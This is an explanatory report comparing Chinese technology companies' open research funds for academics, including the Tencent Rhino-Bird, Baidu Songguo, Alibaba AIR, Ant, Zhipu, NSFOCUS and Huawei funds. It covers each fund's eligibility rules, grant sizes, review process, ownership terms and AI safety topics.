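# Company research funds for Chinese academics working on AI safety

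## What are company open research funds, and why do Chinese academics apply to them?

With an open research fund, a company publishes a call that sets the topics, conditions and dates of a funding round, and any eligible academic can compete for a grant. Several large Chinese technology companies run such funds for university researchers, usually young ones, and offer about a year of funding for work mostly on topics the company chooses. Tencent described the aim in its 2018 call as linking industry practice with academic research. Some of the topics concern AI safety and security, so the funds are one way companies can influence what Chinese academics in that field study.

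The term comes from the official English name of Tencent's scheme, the CCF-Tencent Rhino-Bird Young Faculty Open Research Fund, as it appears in the English guide from the CCF (2020). The CCF is the China Computer Federation, the professional society that co-runs many of the funds. The main ones, with their sponsors and starting years, are:

- CCF-Tencent Rhino-Bird Fund: Tencent, owner of the messaging app WeChat, 2013
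- Alibaba Innovative Research (AIR): Alibaba, the e-commerce group, 2017
- CCF-Baidu Songguo ("Pinecone") Fund: Baidu, the search company, 2020
- CCF-Ant Research Fund: Ant Group, operator of the payment service Alipay, 2020
- CCF-Zhipu Large Model Fund: Zhipu, a developer of large language models, 2022

The date for Alibaba's program comes from Yicai Global's *Alibaba's AIR Program Solicits This Year's Projects*. The other dates come from guides for applicants: CCF (2022) for Tencent's fund, CCF (2020) for Baidu's, CCF (2021) for Ant's and CCF (2022) for Zhipu's.

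Open funds are easy to confuse with commissioned contracts, joint laboratories, internships and state grants. Under a commissioned contract, a client hires a university for a defined job, such as developing a technology or advising on one. Beijing Forestry University (北京林业大学, 2025) recognises such a project by its signed contract. A joint laboratory is a standing organisation with staff from both sides. Alibaba Cloud describes one with Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore that is to run for five years with up to 200 scientists and engineers. An internship brings a student, not a professor, into the company. In a similar programme, NTU doctoral students complete a research project at Alibaba under supervisors from both sides (NTU Singapore, 2022). A state grant comes from the public budget, and a government agency runs the competition.

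The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the main state funder of basic research, runs a joint fund that companies contribute to. Under the fund's February 2026 guide (国家自然科学基金委员会, 2026), the smaller of two kinds of project receives about 2.6 million yuan over four years. By comparison, a main Rhino-Bird grant in 2022 was worth 150,000 to 200,000 yuan for one year.

### Why companies work through the China Computer Federation

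The CCF was founded in 1962. According to its own profile, it has 100,000 paying members, 40 technical committees, a board elected by its members and no government funding. But it is not wholly outside the official system. It belongs to the China Association for Science and Technology, the state-backed umbrella body for scientific societies, according to Springer's page for the journal *CCF Transactions on Pervasive Computing and Interaction*. The CCF publishes a list of recommended international conferences and journals, which gives it some influence over what counts as good work in Chinese computer science.

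A company can run a fund without a society. Alibaba, for example, announced AIR rounds on the website of its own research institute, the DAMO Academy. Tencent shares the running of the Rhino-Bird fund with the CCF. Under the 2022 rules, they jointly invite reviewers from universities and industry. The CCF then signs the agreement with the grantee and the grantee's university on Tencent's behalf, and winners collect their awards at the CCF's annual congress, which draws more than 7,000 people. This gives Tencent a nationwide audience for its call and makes the grant look more like an honour from the profession than a purchase by the company. Tencent has the resources to sign its own contracts, so these benefits are probably why it works with the CCF, though the guide gives no reason for the arrangement.

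Ant Group has similarly worked with a second society, the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence. In June 2026 they issued a joint call for research on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 CAAI-Ant Group Research Fund (AGI Special Program)* (2026).

The topics in a call can still reflect the company's interests when the call carries the society's name. For Alibaba's youth fund with the CCF, the CCF (2022) lists four criteria for reviewers, including how well the proposal matches Alibaba's needs.

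### Vertical and horizontal grants

Chinese universities classify research money by its source, and the classification affects careers. South China Normal University (华南师范大学, 2024) defines vertical projects as those that national or local authorities approve and pay for from public budgets. Horizontal projects are research or services for a client under a technology contract. The client may be a company, a government office, an individual or a social organisation. The CCF is legally a social organisation, so a company grant probably counts as horizontal even when the CCF signs the agreement. However, the university's research office may also recognise other projects as vertical.

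The difference matters when a lecturer applies for promotion. Donghua University in Shanghai (东华大学, 2025) sorts projects into classes A, B and C for promotion, appointments and the selection of graduate supervisors. The NSFC's basic grant for young scientists counts as class B regardless of its size. A development, service or consulting project for a company must bring in at least 1.5 million yuan to reach the same class. Smaller ones go into class C, which covers all other projects that bring the university money.

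Fuzhou University (福州大学, 2020) uses its scale for hiring as well as promotion. It counts the same NSFC grant as a national-level project, and a company-funded science project needs 750,000 yuan to match it. A company-funded science project with between 150,000 and 300,000 yuan counts at city or department level, the lowest level. Small grants still help because the university also adds up the money received across projects, and a total of 800,000 yuan counts as one ordinary provincial project in the sciences.

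Neither university mentions CCF funds in its rule, so a research office may have some discretion. Read literally, though, both rules put a Rhino-Bird grant of 200,000 yuan at the lowest level. Other universities vary. Nantong University (南通大学, 2022) treats a horizontal project as equivalent to a national one, even a major one, if it brings in enough money, while Northwest A&F University (西北农林科技大学, 2022) puts research commissioned by companies under "other projects", below the national and provincial levels.

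The government has told universities to rely less on such counts. The Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security (人力资源社会保障部, 2020) issued guidance with the education ministry on reforming academic titles. In its version for local universities, Chongqing's human resources bureau (重庆市人力资源和社会保障局, 2021) calls for overcoming the habit of judging staff by projects alone, or by papers, titles, degrees or prizes alone. Donghua cites the same central reform plan in the opening article of its 2025 rule but still sets its thresholds in yuan. Promotion is a weak reason to spend time on a company application when an NSFC application could bring more credit.

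### What each side gains

The better reason to apply is to get resources that a young lecturer's university may not be able to supply, most obviously computing power. Tencent offered Rhino-Bird grantees cloud servers with graphics processing units, the chips on which researchers train and run AI models, according to an annex to that year's call (CCF, 2022). Zhipu's fund came with computing time from a third company, and its organisers said they wanted to lower the barrier to research on large models so that every researcher has a chance to take part.

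Company funds can also provide data and access to products, which are harder to get elsewhere. A researcher who wants to test a method on a working messaging service, for example, cannot easily build one in a laboratory. Baidu's 2020 guide promised money, a software platform, data and technical support. Ant offered young academics contact with its business. In the 2025 Rhino-Bird round, Tencent opened up uses of its Hunyuan models, WeChat and its advertising system, according to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's announcement *Prof. Anyi RAO receives 2025 CCF-Tencent Rhino-Bird Fund* (2025).

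However, a grant does not entitle academics to the company's data. Rhino-Bird grantees qualify for a visiting-scholar scheme that offers contact with real applications and data, but both the scholar and the Tencent team must want the visit (CCF, 2020).

The companies get research in return. HKUST reports that the Rhino-Bird fund has led to more than 1,100 papers in leading conferences and journals and more than 390 patent applications since 2013, with some results tested on industrial platforms. Those figures do not show how much of the work would have happened without the fund. Baidu also openly uses its fund to promote PaddlePaddle, its software for building AI models, to academics, and by the 2024 round the CCF (2024) had added promoting Baidu's large language model to the fund's aims. Lecturers who learn Baidu's tools may well teach students with them.

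Recruitment is less explicit. The 2022 Rhino-Bird guide doesn't mention hiring, but applicants must be able to lead a team of students in the project. Tencent's engineers therefore get to know graduates who will soon be looking for jobs, and the company very likely makes use of this.

In the preface to the 2020 Rhino-Bird guide, the CCF (2020) and Tencent gave two goals: raising the academic influence of both sides and putting research results to use. By 2022 they had dropped the mention of influence and kept the one about applications. Grantees must still acknowledge the fund in their papers, so Tencent's name continues to appear in journals.

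### One word for safety and security

The wording of the companies' calls can make AI safety hard to identify. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) points out that Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. In English, safety means preventing harm in general, while security usually implies an attacker, so translators have to choose between them. For example, the Chinese title of a draft national standard on generative AI contains *anquan* twice. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it once as part of "cybersecurity" and once as "safety" in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*.

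Other translators have chosen differently. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019) uses "security" throughout its title and headings, yet it opens with a subject most English-speaking researchers would call safety. The opening passage goes back to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, fictional rules meant to keep robots from harming people.

A research topic with *anquan* in its title can therefore belong to any of four kinds of work. They overlap, but a grant for one may not support any of the others.

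AI safety, in the narrow sense, is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, failure or pursuit of unintended goals. One example is testing whether a model will deceive the people who operate it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety from a small group of scientists in the late 2010s to the founding of CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, whose leading figures have taken part in international discussions of risks from the most advanced models.

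Trustworthy AI is a broader label that covers robustness, privacy, fairness, explainability and reliability. A typical project would try to keep an image classifier accurate when someone has altered a few pixels to fool it. This work can help with AI safety, because unpredictable failures can be dangerous in some settings, but much of it concerns ordinary product quality.

Content safety means detecting and blocking text, images or video that the law or a platform's rules forbid. For example, a filter might stop a chatbot from producing pornography or criticism of the Communist Party's monopoly on power. CSET found that the draft standard was mainly about preventing this sort of output. People disagree about whether this counts as safety at all. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that key parts of the state's approach are themselves unsafe by the standards of freer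 societies. Either way, a Chinese company has to follow the rules on forbidden content to offer a service.

Ordinary cybersecurity protects computers, networks and data from attackers, and it may not involve AI. Cryptography, which the Rhino-Bird fund added to its fields in 2020, is a clear example.

Companies can tell these kinds of work apart. The newsletter AI Safety in China summarised an Alibaba report that dealt separately with alignment (making a model's behaviour match the intentions and values of the people it serves), red teaming (attacking one's own model to find its faults) and tools for screening content. Project titles in a call for proposals are often less clear. Alibaba's topic list with the CCF (2022) includes a project on tracing where videos on social networks came from. A platform could use the result to find the source of forbidden clips, but could equally use it against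 copyright theft or AI-generated fakes.

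## How does the CCF-Tencent Rhino-Bird Fund work?

Tencent and the CCF run the Rhino-Bird Fund on a yearly cycle. They publish the call in mid-May, take applications for a month and announce the winners at the end of July. The winners have about a year to do the research, and they present it in October of the following year. The fullest rules are in the CCF's 2022 guide and the fund's 2023 application guide, *2023年度 CCF-腾讯犀牛鸟基金项目申报指南* (2023). Some rules may have changed since then, but the calendar seems to have stayed the same. The 2025 results came out on 31 July, according to HKUST, and its *Prof. Fangneng Zhan Receives Recognition from the 2026 CCF-Tencent Rhino-Bird Fund* (2026) gives the same date for the 2026 results.

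### Who can apply

The fund is for academics near the start of their careers. In 2022, applicants needed a full-time teaching or research post at a university or research institute, in China or abroad. Men could be at most 36 on 1 January of that year, and women at most 41. Men could have worked at universities or research institutes for up to five years since finishing their master's or doctorate, and women for up to ten. The guides give no reason for the difference, but the organisers probably want to allow for time spent having and raising children.

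The CCF-Tencent Rhino-Bird Fund had the same age limits in 2020 and 2023, but in 2023 it changed its rules on postdoctoral researchers, who hold temporary research posts after a doctorate. It excluded current postdocs but stopped counting postdoctoral years towards the limit on experience, which helped people who had taken longer to get a permanent job. Someone with three years as a postdoc and four as a lecturer was eligible under the new wording, but would probably have been ineligible under the old wording, which counted all seven years.

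Each person can submit one application a year, and winners can't apply in the next round. Before applying, applicants must check that their university can sign a research agreement as the project's host and that they can sign a confidentiality agreement themselves. They therefore have to accept some secrecy in principle before they know what Tencent might want to protect.

### One topic per applicant

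The CCF's topic list for 2022 is an 18-page annex that groups topics into fields of very different sizes. Carbon neutrality had one topic, on scheduling data centres' computing work around their energy supply, while smart transport had at least five. Applicants choose one topic and write a proposal for it, even if their research spans two. Under the written rules, someone whose research fits none of the topics cannot apply.

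Tencent and the CCF loosened this a little in 2023. According to *Professor Zeyu Wang receives CCF Tencent Hornbill Fund and Project Tantrum 2023* (2023), a notice from HKUST's Guangzhou campus that translates the fund's name differently, 13 of that year's 28 topics concerned large models. Academics could also propose their own ideas, but only within a subject the organisers had already chosen, the use of large models in other fields.

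### How reviewers choose

The reviewers had about six weeks in 2022. They decide who wins and how much each winner gets. They use three criteria:

- the purpose, significance, novelty and feasibility of the project
- the applicant's plan and the value of what it should produce
- the academic ability of the applicant and the team

The guides do not give weights for these. According to HKUST(GZ), the experts assessed proposals in 2023 by correspondence and then in meetings.

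Unlike Alibaba's youth fund, the Rhino-Bird Fund does not ask reviewers how well a proposal matches the company's needs. That criterion would add little, because nearly every proposal responds to a topic on the fund's own list. It would be more useful to know how many of the reviewers work for Tencent and whether the team behind a topic votes on proposals for it, but the rules don't specify either.

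### From the award to the final defence

For a lecturer who won a grant on 29 July 2022, the schedule listed a first stage in August that the CCF's 2020 English guide translated as "corporate research". This probably meant discussions with the Tencent team interested in the topic. The project then formally began.

The lecturer would still lose the grant if they or the university delayed the agreement for more than three months after the award results. An agreement signed on the last possible day, in late October, would have left only about eleven months before the research results were due. The midterm report would have been due within about five months.

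For that report, the lecturer filled in a form and attended a progress meeting in March 2023. The project ended on 30 September 2023, and the results were due the same day. In October the lecturer had to attend the final defence in person at the CCF's annual congress, where a panel of experts graded the work and decided on prizes.

The CCF's 2022 guide has stricter rules for grantees who withdraw than for those whose projects do poorly. Nobody else can take over a grant. A grantee who stops for personal reasons has to explain how they spent the money and return whatever is left. Winners are not supposed to turn down a grant, and one who has to must submit a statement with the university's official seal. But no rule makes a grantee repay the money because the results were poor. Under the guide, the worst consequence of a bad final defence appears to be not getting a prize.

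This suits research, where many reasonable ideas fail, but the schedule favours projects that can show progress quickly, because a midterm report is due seven months after the award. A lecturer who needs a year just to collect data would struggle to finish on time.

### Who owns the results

The author, the university and Tencent jointly own whatever the project produces, including papers, books, patents and source code. If a grantee writes software that finds faults in language models, for example, Tencent becomes a part-owner.

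The terms of joint ownership can vary widely, and the guides leave them to the agreement that the parties sign. A grantee would want to know whether they can release their code without asking Tencent, and whether Tencent can read a paper before they submit it to a journal. No rule in the guides lets Tencent block a paper, and the organisers clearly expect papers to appear, since they collect them in the CCF's digital library or in Tencent's internal one. The confidentiality agreement is more likely to cause trouble, because it could limit what a grantee may write about a project that used private data or exposed a weakness in a Tencent product.

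Papers and books from the project must carry an acknowledgement line, which in English reads "Sponsored by CCF-Tencent Open Fund". In 2020, a second version applied to topics paid for by WeBank, an online bank backed by Tencent. The CCF listed these topics under blockchain and big data.

People can find papers that the fund supported by searching for the line, but a search will miss some. The rule applies to work published during the project, and papers often come out after a one-year grant has ended. Many grantees will add the line to later papers anyway, though the guides don't clearly require it. The prescribed wording also leaves out the grant's year and topic, so readers can't tell from it which call the grant came from.

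### How grantees get follow-on money

In 2020, Tencent and the CCF added a scholar award that offers grantees a second year, along with prizes for individuals. The second year may be the most valuable prize for many grantees, because one year is short for a research project.

Grantees who pass the final defence receive individual prize money according to their rank, and those who fail receive none. The CCF's 2022 description of the award does not give the amounts.

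To get follow-on money, a grantee and a Tencent research team first have to choose each other. They agree on what to study and how much it will cost, and the Tencent team then applies to the office that runs the fund. The office picks projects based on their content and the grantee's rank at the final defence, and provides matching money for the ones it picks.

In 2020 the CCF limited this matching money to five projects. Since the fund planned 25 to 35 main grants that year, at most one grantee in five could expect it. The limit was gone by 2022.

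Tencent's staff have much more control at this stage than in the first competition. An academic can win a first grant by persuading a panel that includes outside experts. To get a second, they need a Tencent team that wants to work with them and will submit the application. The term "matching" also suggests that the team pays part of the cost from its own budget. If so, it will probably favour work it can use. A grantee with an excellent paper on a problem that no Tencent team cares about would get a prize but no further funding.

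### Smaller awards and rejected proposals

The fund has also offered several smaller awards. In 2022 Tencent planned to give three to five grantees 50,000 yuan each to work on technical standards, for example by drafting proposals for standards bodies. Tencent's intellectual property team ran this scheme.

The Creativity Fund was for applicants who did not win a main grant. They had to opt in when they first applied, and reviewers looked through the rejected proposals for ideas worth patenting. Tencent planned 15 to 25 of these awards in 2022. Tencent covered the cost of the patent application, and the applicant received 50,000 yuan once the patent number arrived. Under the terms the CCF published, Tencent and the applicant's university owned the patent together, and Tencent had a priority right to use it for free.

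This was a good deal for Tencent, which paid about a third of the smallest main grant for part-ownership of an idea that had lost the main competition. The deal was also reasonable for the applicant, who would otherwise have got nothing, although the terms do not list the inventor among the patent's owners.

The 2023 guide mentions neither scheme. Under the 2020 rules, grantees could also visit Tencent, and the visits could be quite flexible. The CCF gave the example of an academic who spends one week a month at Tencent for three months, with an allowance from the company. The visits were gone from the guide by 2022, and by 2023 the scholar award was the only one of these extras left.

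### How big the fund is

The number of topics fell by a fifth in 2023 and has since risen to its highest level in the five rounds below.

| Round | Fields | Topics | Planned awards | Grant size (yuan) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8 | 35 | 25–35 | 150,000–200,000 | CCF |
| 2022 | 12 | 35 | 30–40 | 150,000–200,000 | CCF |
| 2023 | 5 | 28 | 20–30 | 150,000–200,000 | CCF-Tencent Rhino-Bird Fund |
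| 2025 | 6 | 39 | not given | not given | HKUST |
| 2026 | 7 | 43 | not given | not given | HKUST |

The number of topics matters more to an applicant than the number of fields, which is a poor guide to a call's breadth because the organisers can group similar topics in different ways. From 2020 to 2023, the number of topics was close to the number of planned awards, so on average each topic had money for about one person. In 2023 the fund chose 26 people for 28 topics, so at least two topics had no grantee.

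The grants are small. At 150,000 to 200,000 yuan each, the 26 grants of 2023 would have cost 3.9 million to 5.2 million yuan in total, about as much as one and a half to two of the smaller projects under the state science foundation's joint fund.

### The chances of winning

About 11% of applicants win a grant. The best evidence comes from 2023, when the fund received more than 230 applications from nearly 90 universities and chose 26 people, according to HKUST(GZ).

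The fund's whole history gives a rougher estimate of the success rate. By HKUST's count, more than 2,800 academics applied between 2013 and 2025, or about 215 a year if spread evenly over 13 rounds. At that rate, between 9% and 14% of applicants would win with the 20 to 30 awards planned for 2023, and between 14% and 19% with the 30 to 40 planned for 2022.

This calculation assumes steady interest in the fund, which is unlikely because AI research grew so much over those 13 years. It also assumes that each person applied once and that the fund made as many awards as it planned. If many people applied several times, the true rate per application is lower. The total may also leave out the 2025 round, in which case the average rises to about 233 applicants a year and the full range becomes 9% to 17%. The actual result for 2023 is near the bottom of these ranges, so the top is probably not a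 useful guide for applicants.

Two other figures in HKUST's notices are harder to interpret because the university did not explain who was counted. It wrote in 2025 that its professor Anyi Rao had won a place "among over 300 distinguished scholars", and in 2026 that Fangneng Zhan was "joining 370 outstanding scholars".

HKUST's figures, over 300 for 2025 and 370 for 2026, are very unlikely to be the number of winners in a single year. Even at the smallest grant size of earlier rounds, 370 grants would cost 55.5 million yuan, more than ten times the cost of the 2023 round. The figures could be the number of applicants each year, since a rise from 230 in 2023 to these levels is believable. They could also be the total number of winners since 2013. At 26 grants a year, that total would have reached 338 in 2025 and 364 in 2026, very close to HKUST's figures. The word "among" fits applicants better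 and "joining" fits the total number of winners better, so the meaning remains unclear.

The success rate is similar under either reading of the figures. If they are numbers of applicants and the fund still makes about one award per topic, the rate is 13% (39 awards among 300 people) or 12% (43 among 370). If they are totals of all winners to date, the rate is 11% (300 winners out of 2,800 applicants).

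On the second reading, with a little over 300 grants, the 1,100 papers that HKUST credits to the fund would come to three or more per grant. That is a lot for one year and at most 200,000 yuan, so other funders probably paid for much of the same work.

### Other grants with the Rhino-Bird name

Tencent also uses the Rhino-Bird name for grants outside the CCF fund. In 2024 its AI Lab ran a Rhino-Bird programme that planned to fund 18 to 21 projects in areas such as language processing and robotics. The programme received 177 applications and accepted about 11% of them, according to the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen.

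Tencent's 2025 Rhino-Bird Fund in FinTech was almost certainly a separate competition from the CCF fund. Shenzhen University's *Assistant Professor Liu Dugang recieved the 2025 Tencent Rhino-Bird Fund in FinTech* (2025) does not mention the CCF, and the university announced the award on 4 June, a date when the CCF fund was still taking applications in 2022 and 2023. Nearly 600 academics applied and about 11% succeeded, which would make about 65 winners, though they may not all have been in financial technology. Anyone who counts Tencent's grants from university news pages without checking for the CCF's name will credit the CCF fund with projects that never went through its call.

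## How do the funds of Baidu, Alibaba, Ant and other companies differ?

The other companies' funds also pay academics to spend about a year on a topic, usually one the company has chosen, but the amounts and requirements vary widely. In 2023 Huawei offered 400,000 to 600,000 yuan for a software project and normally wanted the source code. NSFOCUS, a Chinese cybersecurity company, set its minimum at 80,000 yuan and usually asked for source code, a paper and a patent application. Baidu required grantees to use its own AI software and to make some of their results public.

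These differences are probably deliberate, because much of the other text is standard. The 2023 guides for NSFOCUS's fund and a fund run by the chipmaker Phytium share an almost identical sentence about combining outside research ability with the value of the company's products. Baidu, Alibaba, Ant and NSFOCUS all allow three months for signing the agreement and expect applicants to confirm that they can sign a confidentiality agreement.

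### Baidu's Songguo Fund

The Songguo Fund held its first round in 2020. Baidu and the CCF then published topic lists for 2022 and 2023, and a full guide in July 2024. No call for 2025 or 2026 seems to be public, so the fund may have ended or changed its name.

According to the CCF, applicants to the 2024 round of Baidu's fund needed a full-time post at a university or research institute, in China or abroad, and either a doctorate or a senior professional title. Both men and women had to have been born in 1984 or later. Baidu planned 15 to 30 grants of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan each, for a total of 1.5 million to 6 million yuan.

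The grants nominally lasted a year, but winners signed agreements in November 2024 and had to submit and defend their results in July 2025, about eight months later.

Baidu and the CCF invited reviewers from universities and industry, who chose the projects and set the funding for each. The first of their three criteria was whether the applicant could use Baidu's PaddlePaddle software and its ERNIE family of large models, and would release part of the results as open source. A researcher whose existing code ran on another framework, such as PyTorch, would have had to rewrite some of it to compete. The second criterion was the project's feasibility, novelty and overall value.

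For seven of the eight topic categories, grantees had to deliver at least one open-source result. The CCF accepted code, models and prototypes, as well as papers, patents and tutorials based on PaddlePaddle. In the eighth category, for building datasets, grantees had to produce a specialist dataset with at least three types of data, such as text, images and audio, as well as a tool or agent built on ERNIE and a report evaluating models on the dataset. All grantees also had to give Baidu feedback on PaddlePaddle.

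The grantee, the university and Baidu jointly own the results. Joint ownership matters less than it would without the fund's open-source rule, because anyone can use code released under an open licence. It still matters for patents and anything the grantee keeps private.

### Alibaba's AIR program and its successors

Alibaba started Alibaba Innovative Research (AIR) in 2017 and ran it for several years without the CCF. *How Alibaba's Global Innovation Program Is Accelerating AI Research with 50+ Universities*, from the company's technology channel, Alibaba Cloud Developer, describes how the 2018 program was meant to work. Alibaba would share real business problems, and its staff and the academics would define the research questions and work on them together. If Alibaba followed this process, academics had more influence over the questions than they would with a fixed topic list.

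The program was also unusually international. By 2020 more than 100 universities and research institutes had taken part, including Princeton, Cambridge and ETH Zurich, according to Yicai Global. That year's call covered 12 fields, from quantum technology to security.

In 2021 Alibaba and the CCF set up a version called the CCF-AIR Youth Fund. The CCF posted an Alibaba topic list that November, and a second batch of 13 topics followed in May 2022. The terms for that batch come from the guide by the CCF (2022):

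- **Applicants:** full-time academics anywhere in the world. Despite the fund's name, there was no age limit, and CCF members had priority over equally good applicants.
- **Money:** up to 300,000 yuan for one year, with possible renewal for projects that went well.
- **Selection:** experts from Alibaba and from universities reviewed the proposals together.
- **Ownership:** the parties negotiated it for each project.
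- **Results:** these depended on the project and could include papers, patents, source code, a prototype or a demonstration.

Applicants had less than four weeks to respond, which favoured people who already had a suitable idea or knew someone at Alibaba.

No later AIR call seems to be public. Parts of Alibaba have since run their own funds with the CCF. Alibaba Cloud's Yaochi fund offered eight topics on databases in 2024, according to the CCF's topic list (2024). Alimama, Alibaba's advertising business, launched another fund in May 2024 with ten projects on large models. Alimama Tech's *CCF‑Alibaba Mama Technology Fund Launch and Large‑Model Forum (May 18, 2024)* (2024) lists their subjects as e-commerce search and recommendation, text generation that draws on specialist knowledge, and legal AI. The grant sizes and ownership terms of the Yaochi and Alimama funds do not seem to be public.

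This change probably makes Alibaba's money harder to get for research that no single business needs. A database team has more reason to fund better databases than research on how AI systems in general might fail.

Alibaba also has a more flexible scheme, the DAMO Academy Young Fellow Award, which it set up in 2018. Alibaba DAMO Academy (2024) describes it as an award for outstanding young scholars who do full-time research in China. The prize is for the person, so winners do not have to answer a company's research question. But it can't really replace AIR, because it goes to people who have already done well and a project grant can help someone start.

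### Ant's research funds

Ant's fund has no age limit and pays more per project than Baidu's. In its first round, in 2020, Ant planned to spend 5 million yuan on grants of 150,000 to 500,000 yuan each, according to the CCF. In 2021 it raised the budget to at least 6 million yuan and narrowed the grant range to 250,000–400,000 yuan.

By the summer of 2025, the CCF‑Ant Research Fund had supported more than 150 projects with over 50 million yuan, according to AntTech's *Explore the 2025 CCF‑Ant Research Fund* (2025). That is about 330,000 yuan per project. If Ant spent only what it planned in the first two rounds, about 39 million yuan was left for 2022 to 2024, or 13 million a year. This would be more than double the 2021 minimum and well above the maximum possible cost of Tencent's 2023 Rhino-Bird grants, 5.2 million yuan.

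The number of topics in a call can overstate how much research Ant paid for. The 2021 call had 51 topics (CCF, 2021), but Ant's minimum of 6 million yuan would have paid for only 15 to 24 grants. Unless Ant spent far more than that, most of the topics went unfunded. The 2025 call was more realistic, with 50 topics and up to 50 projects.

Applicants to Ant's fund need a full-time academic post, and by 2025 Ant had excluded postdocs. As in Alibaba's youth fund, CCF members have priority over equally good non-members. In 2020 and 2021, experts from Ant and from universities jointly reviewed proposals, and one of their four criteria was how well a proposal matched Ant's needs.

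The parties negotiated ownership for each project. The general list of possible results was the same as Alibaba's, but individual topics had more specific targets. In its 2021 topic list, Ant asked for one paper submitted to a conference in the CCF's top category and at least one patent from a project on managing cloud systems automatically. This was a fairly mild demand, because the paper did not have to be accepted.

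Pages of that list still carried a footer marking them as confidential information of Ant and Alibaba, although the CCF had published it. Ant's teams therefore probably wrote the topics as an internal document, which would also explain why many of them read like descriptions of a team's current problems.

Ant was more open than Tencent about contact with students. Grantees' students could intern at the company to see real industrial problems, and grantees could visit for three to 12 months if both sides agreed.

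Ant has also run separate funds for particular fields. Its fund for green computing, which aims to reduce the energy computing uses, supported 27 projects at 19 universities in 2022, according to AntTech's *CCF‑Ant Group Green Computing Research Fund 2022* (2022). Ant committed another 5 million yuan to green computing in October 2024, according to AntTech's *Ant Group and CCF Launch Third‑Phase Green Computing and Privacy Computing Funds* (2024). Ant's total of 150 projects may include projects from these funds. If it does not, Ant has spent considerably more than 50 million yuan.

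Ant's June 2026 call on artificial general intelligence, run with the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (CAAI), had 26 topics and offered 300,000 yuan for each one-year project. The call's conditions, as listed by NYU Shanghai, were stricter than the CCF fund's, since applicants had to be CAAI members and have either a doctorate or the right to supervise graduate students. It is unclear whether Ant also ran its CCF fund in 2026.

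### Zhipu's large-model fund

Zhipu gave academics more freedom to choose their own question. Its 2022 call with the CCF listed two research directions and 15 topics, but the CCF called the topics "suggested" and described the scope as "including but not limited to" several uses of large models, so academics could probably also propose topics that weren't listed.

Applicants needed a doctorate in AI or data science, a research post at a university or institute, and a good research record on pretrained models, which are trained on large amounts of general data before being adapted to a task. There was no age limit. The CCF and Zhipu jointly organised the review. They offered 100,000 to 200,000 yuan for one year, as well as computing power from Paratera, a Beijing company that sells access to supercomputers. The amount of computing power depended on the project, and for some grantees it may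 have been worth more than the money.

Grantees could spend the money on project costs other than donations, investments, sponsorship, fines and degree courses for staff. The author, the university and Zhipu jointly own the results. The guide does not list required results, so the individual agreements presumably set them.

The schedule was slow for a fast-moving field. Applications opened on 12 October 2022, and the review could last until 31 March 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT seven weeks after applications opened, so early applicants might have had to rethink their projects before starting them. Grantees had until the end of 2023 to submit their results.

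### NSFOCUS's Kunpeng Fund

NSFOCUS's Kunpeng Fund is the closest of these schemes to a commissioned contract. The company describes the fund's projects as small and says they should improve its products. The fund ran in 2023 and 2024, and the number of topics rose from 10 to 23.

It is also harder for junior academics to enter. In 2023 applicants needed a senior professional title or a doctorate, but by 2024 they needed both. This excluded most new lecturers, who are the intended applicants for Tencent's and Baidu's funds. Applicants also had to work in China.

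Applicants presented their proposals in mid-October 2024. Experts considered each project's scientific content and market prospects, and the type and number of results it promised. According to the CCF, a joint team from the CCF and NSFOCUS then made the final choice based on the experts' opinions and the company's circumstances. NSFOCUS could therefore reject a project that the experts liked.

The company also keeps more control after the award. It can send people to inspect the work, and the CCF pays the university in stages that depend partly on these inspections. A grantee who abandons a project for personal reasons must return money as the contract specifies.

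The required results are very specific. For a 2024 project on detecting phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, a grantee had to:

- identify at least 95% of phishing sites
- take no more than 20 seconds per site
- provide a prototype, its source code and a collection of phishing sites
- publish a paper jointly with the company in a venue in the top two categories of the CCF's list
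- apply for a patent jointly with the company and write a technical report

Of the 23 topics in 2024, 22 required a paper and a patent application, which is a lot of work for a grant that could be as small as 80,000 yuan. The paper is harder to deliver than the one in Ant's example because the grantee has to publish it as well as submit it, and peer review can take up much of a one-year project.

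The project leader, the university and NSFOCUS jointly own the results, and NSFOCUS has a priority right to use them for free. A university that wanted to license the software to a competitor would need to check the agreement.

### Huawei's Populus Fund

Huawei's Populus Fund offered the largest grants for which figures are available. In April 2023 its software-engineering group published a call with nine topics and a budget of 5.6 million to 6.5 million yuan. Each project could normally receive 400,000 to 600,000 yuan for one year, according to the CCF (2023). One topic, on using large models to develop software, had eight subtopics, and Huawei expected to choose about four proposals for it. One grant for each of the other eight topics would have brought the total to about 12.

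Academics could submit separate proposals for several of the eight subtopics, whereas Tencent and Ant allow only one application per person. The call does not specify who could apply or who would own the results. It gives little detail about how reviewers would choose, except that they would consider the large-model proposals together.

Under the call, results should normally include source code. Many topics also had numerical targets. For example, a project on finding unknown flaws in open-source software had to discover more than 20 in real projects. In another topic, Huawei acknowledged that one of its code-checking methods raised many false alarms and missed many faults. Academics rarely get such a direct account of what doesn't work inside a company, and it could be very useful to those who want to work on practical problems.

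### How the terms compare

All the funds in the table pay for about one year of research. The Alimama and Yaochi funds are not in the table because their main terms do not seem to be public.

| Fund and round | Who can apply | Grant (yuan) | Who owns the results | Required results | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu Songguo, 2024 | Academics born in 1984 or later | 100,000–200,000 | Author, university and Baidu | At least one open-source result | CCF |
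| CCF-AIR, 2022 | Full-time academics | Up to 300,000 | Negotiated | Depends on project | CCF |
| CCF-Ant, 2021 | Full-time academics | 250,000–400,000 | Negotiated | Depends on topic | CCF |
| CAAI-Ant, 2026 | CAAI members with a doctorate or the right to supervise | 300,000 | Not found | Not found | NYU Shanghai |
| Zhipu, 2022 | AI researchers with a doctorate | 100,000–200,000 plus computing power | Author, university and Zhipu | Not listed | CCF |
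| NSFOCUS Kunpeng, 2024 | Senior academics in China with a doctorate | At least 80,000 | Leader, university and NSFOCUS | Usually source code, paper, patent application and report | CCF |
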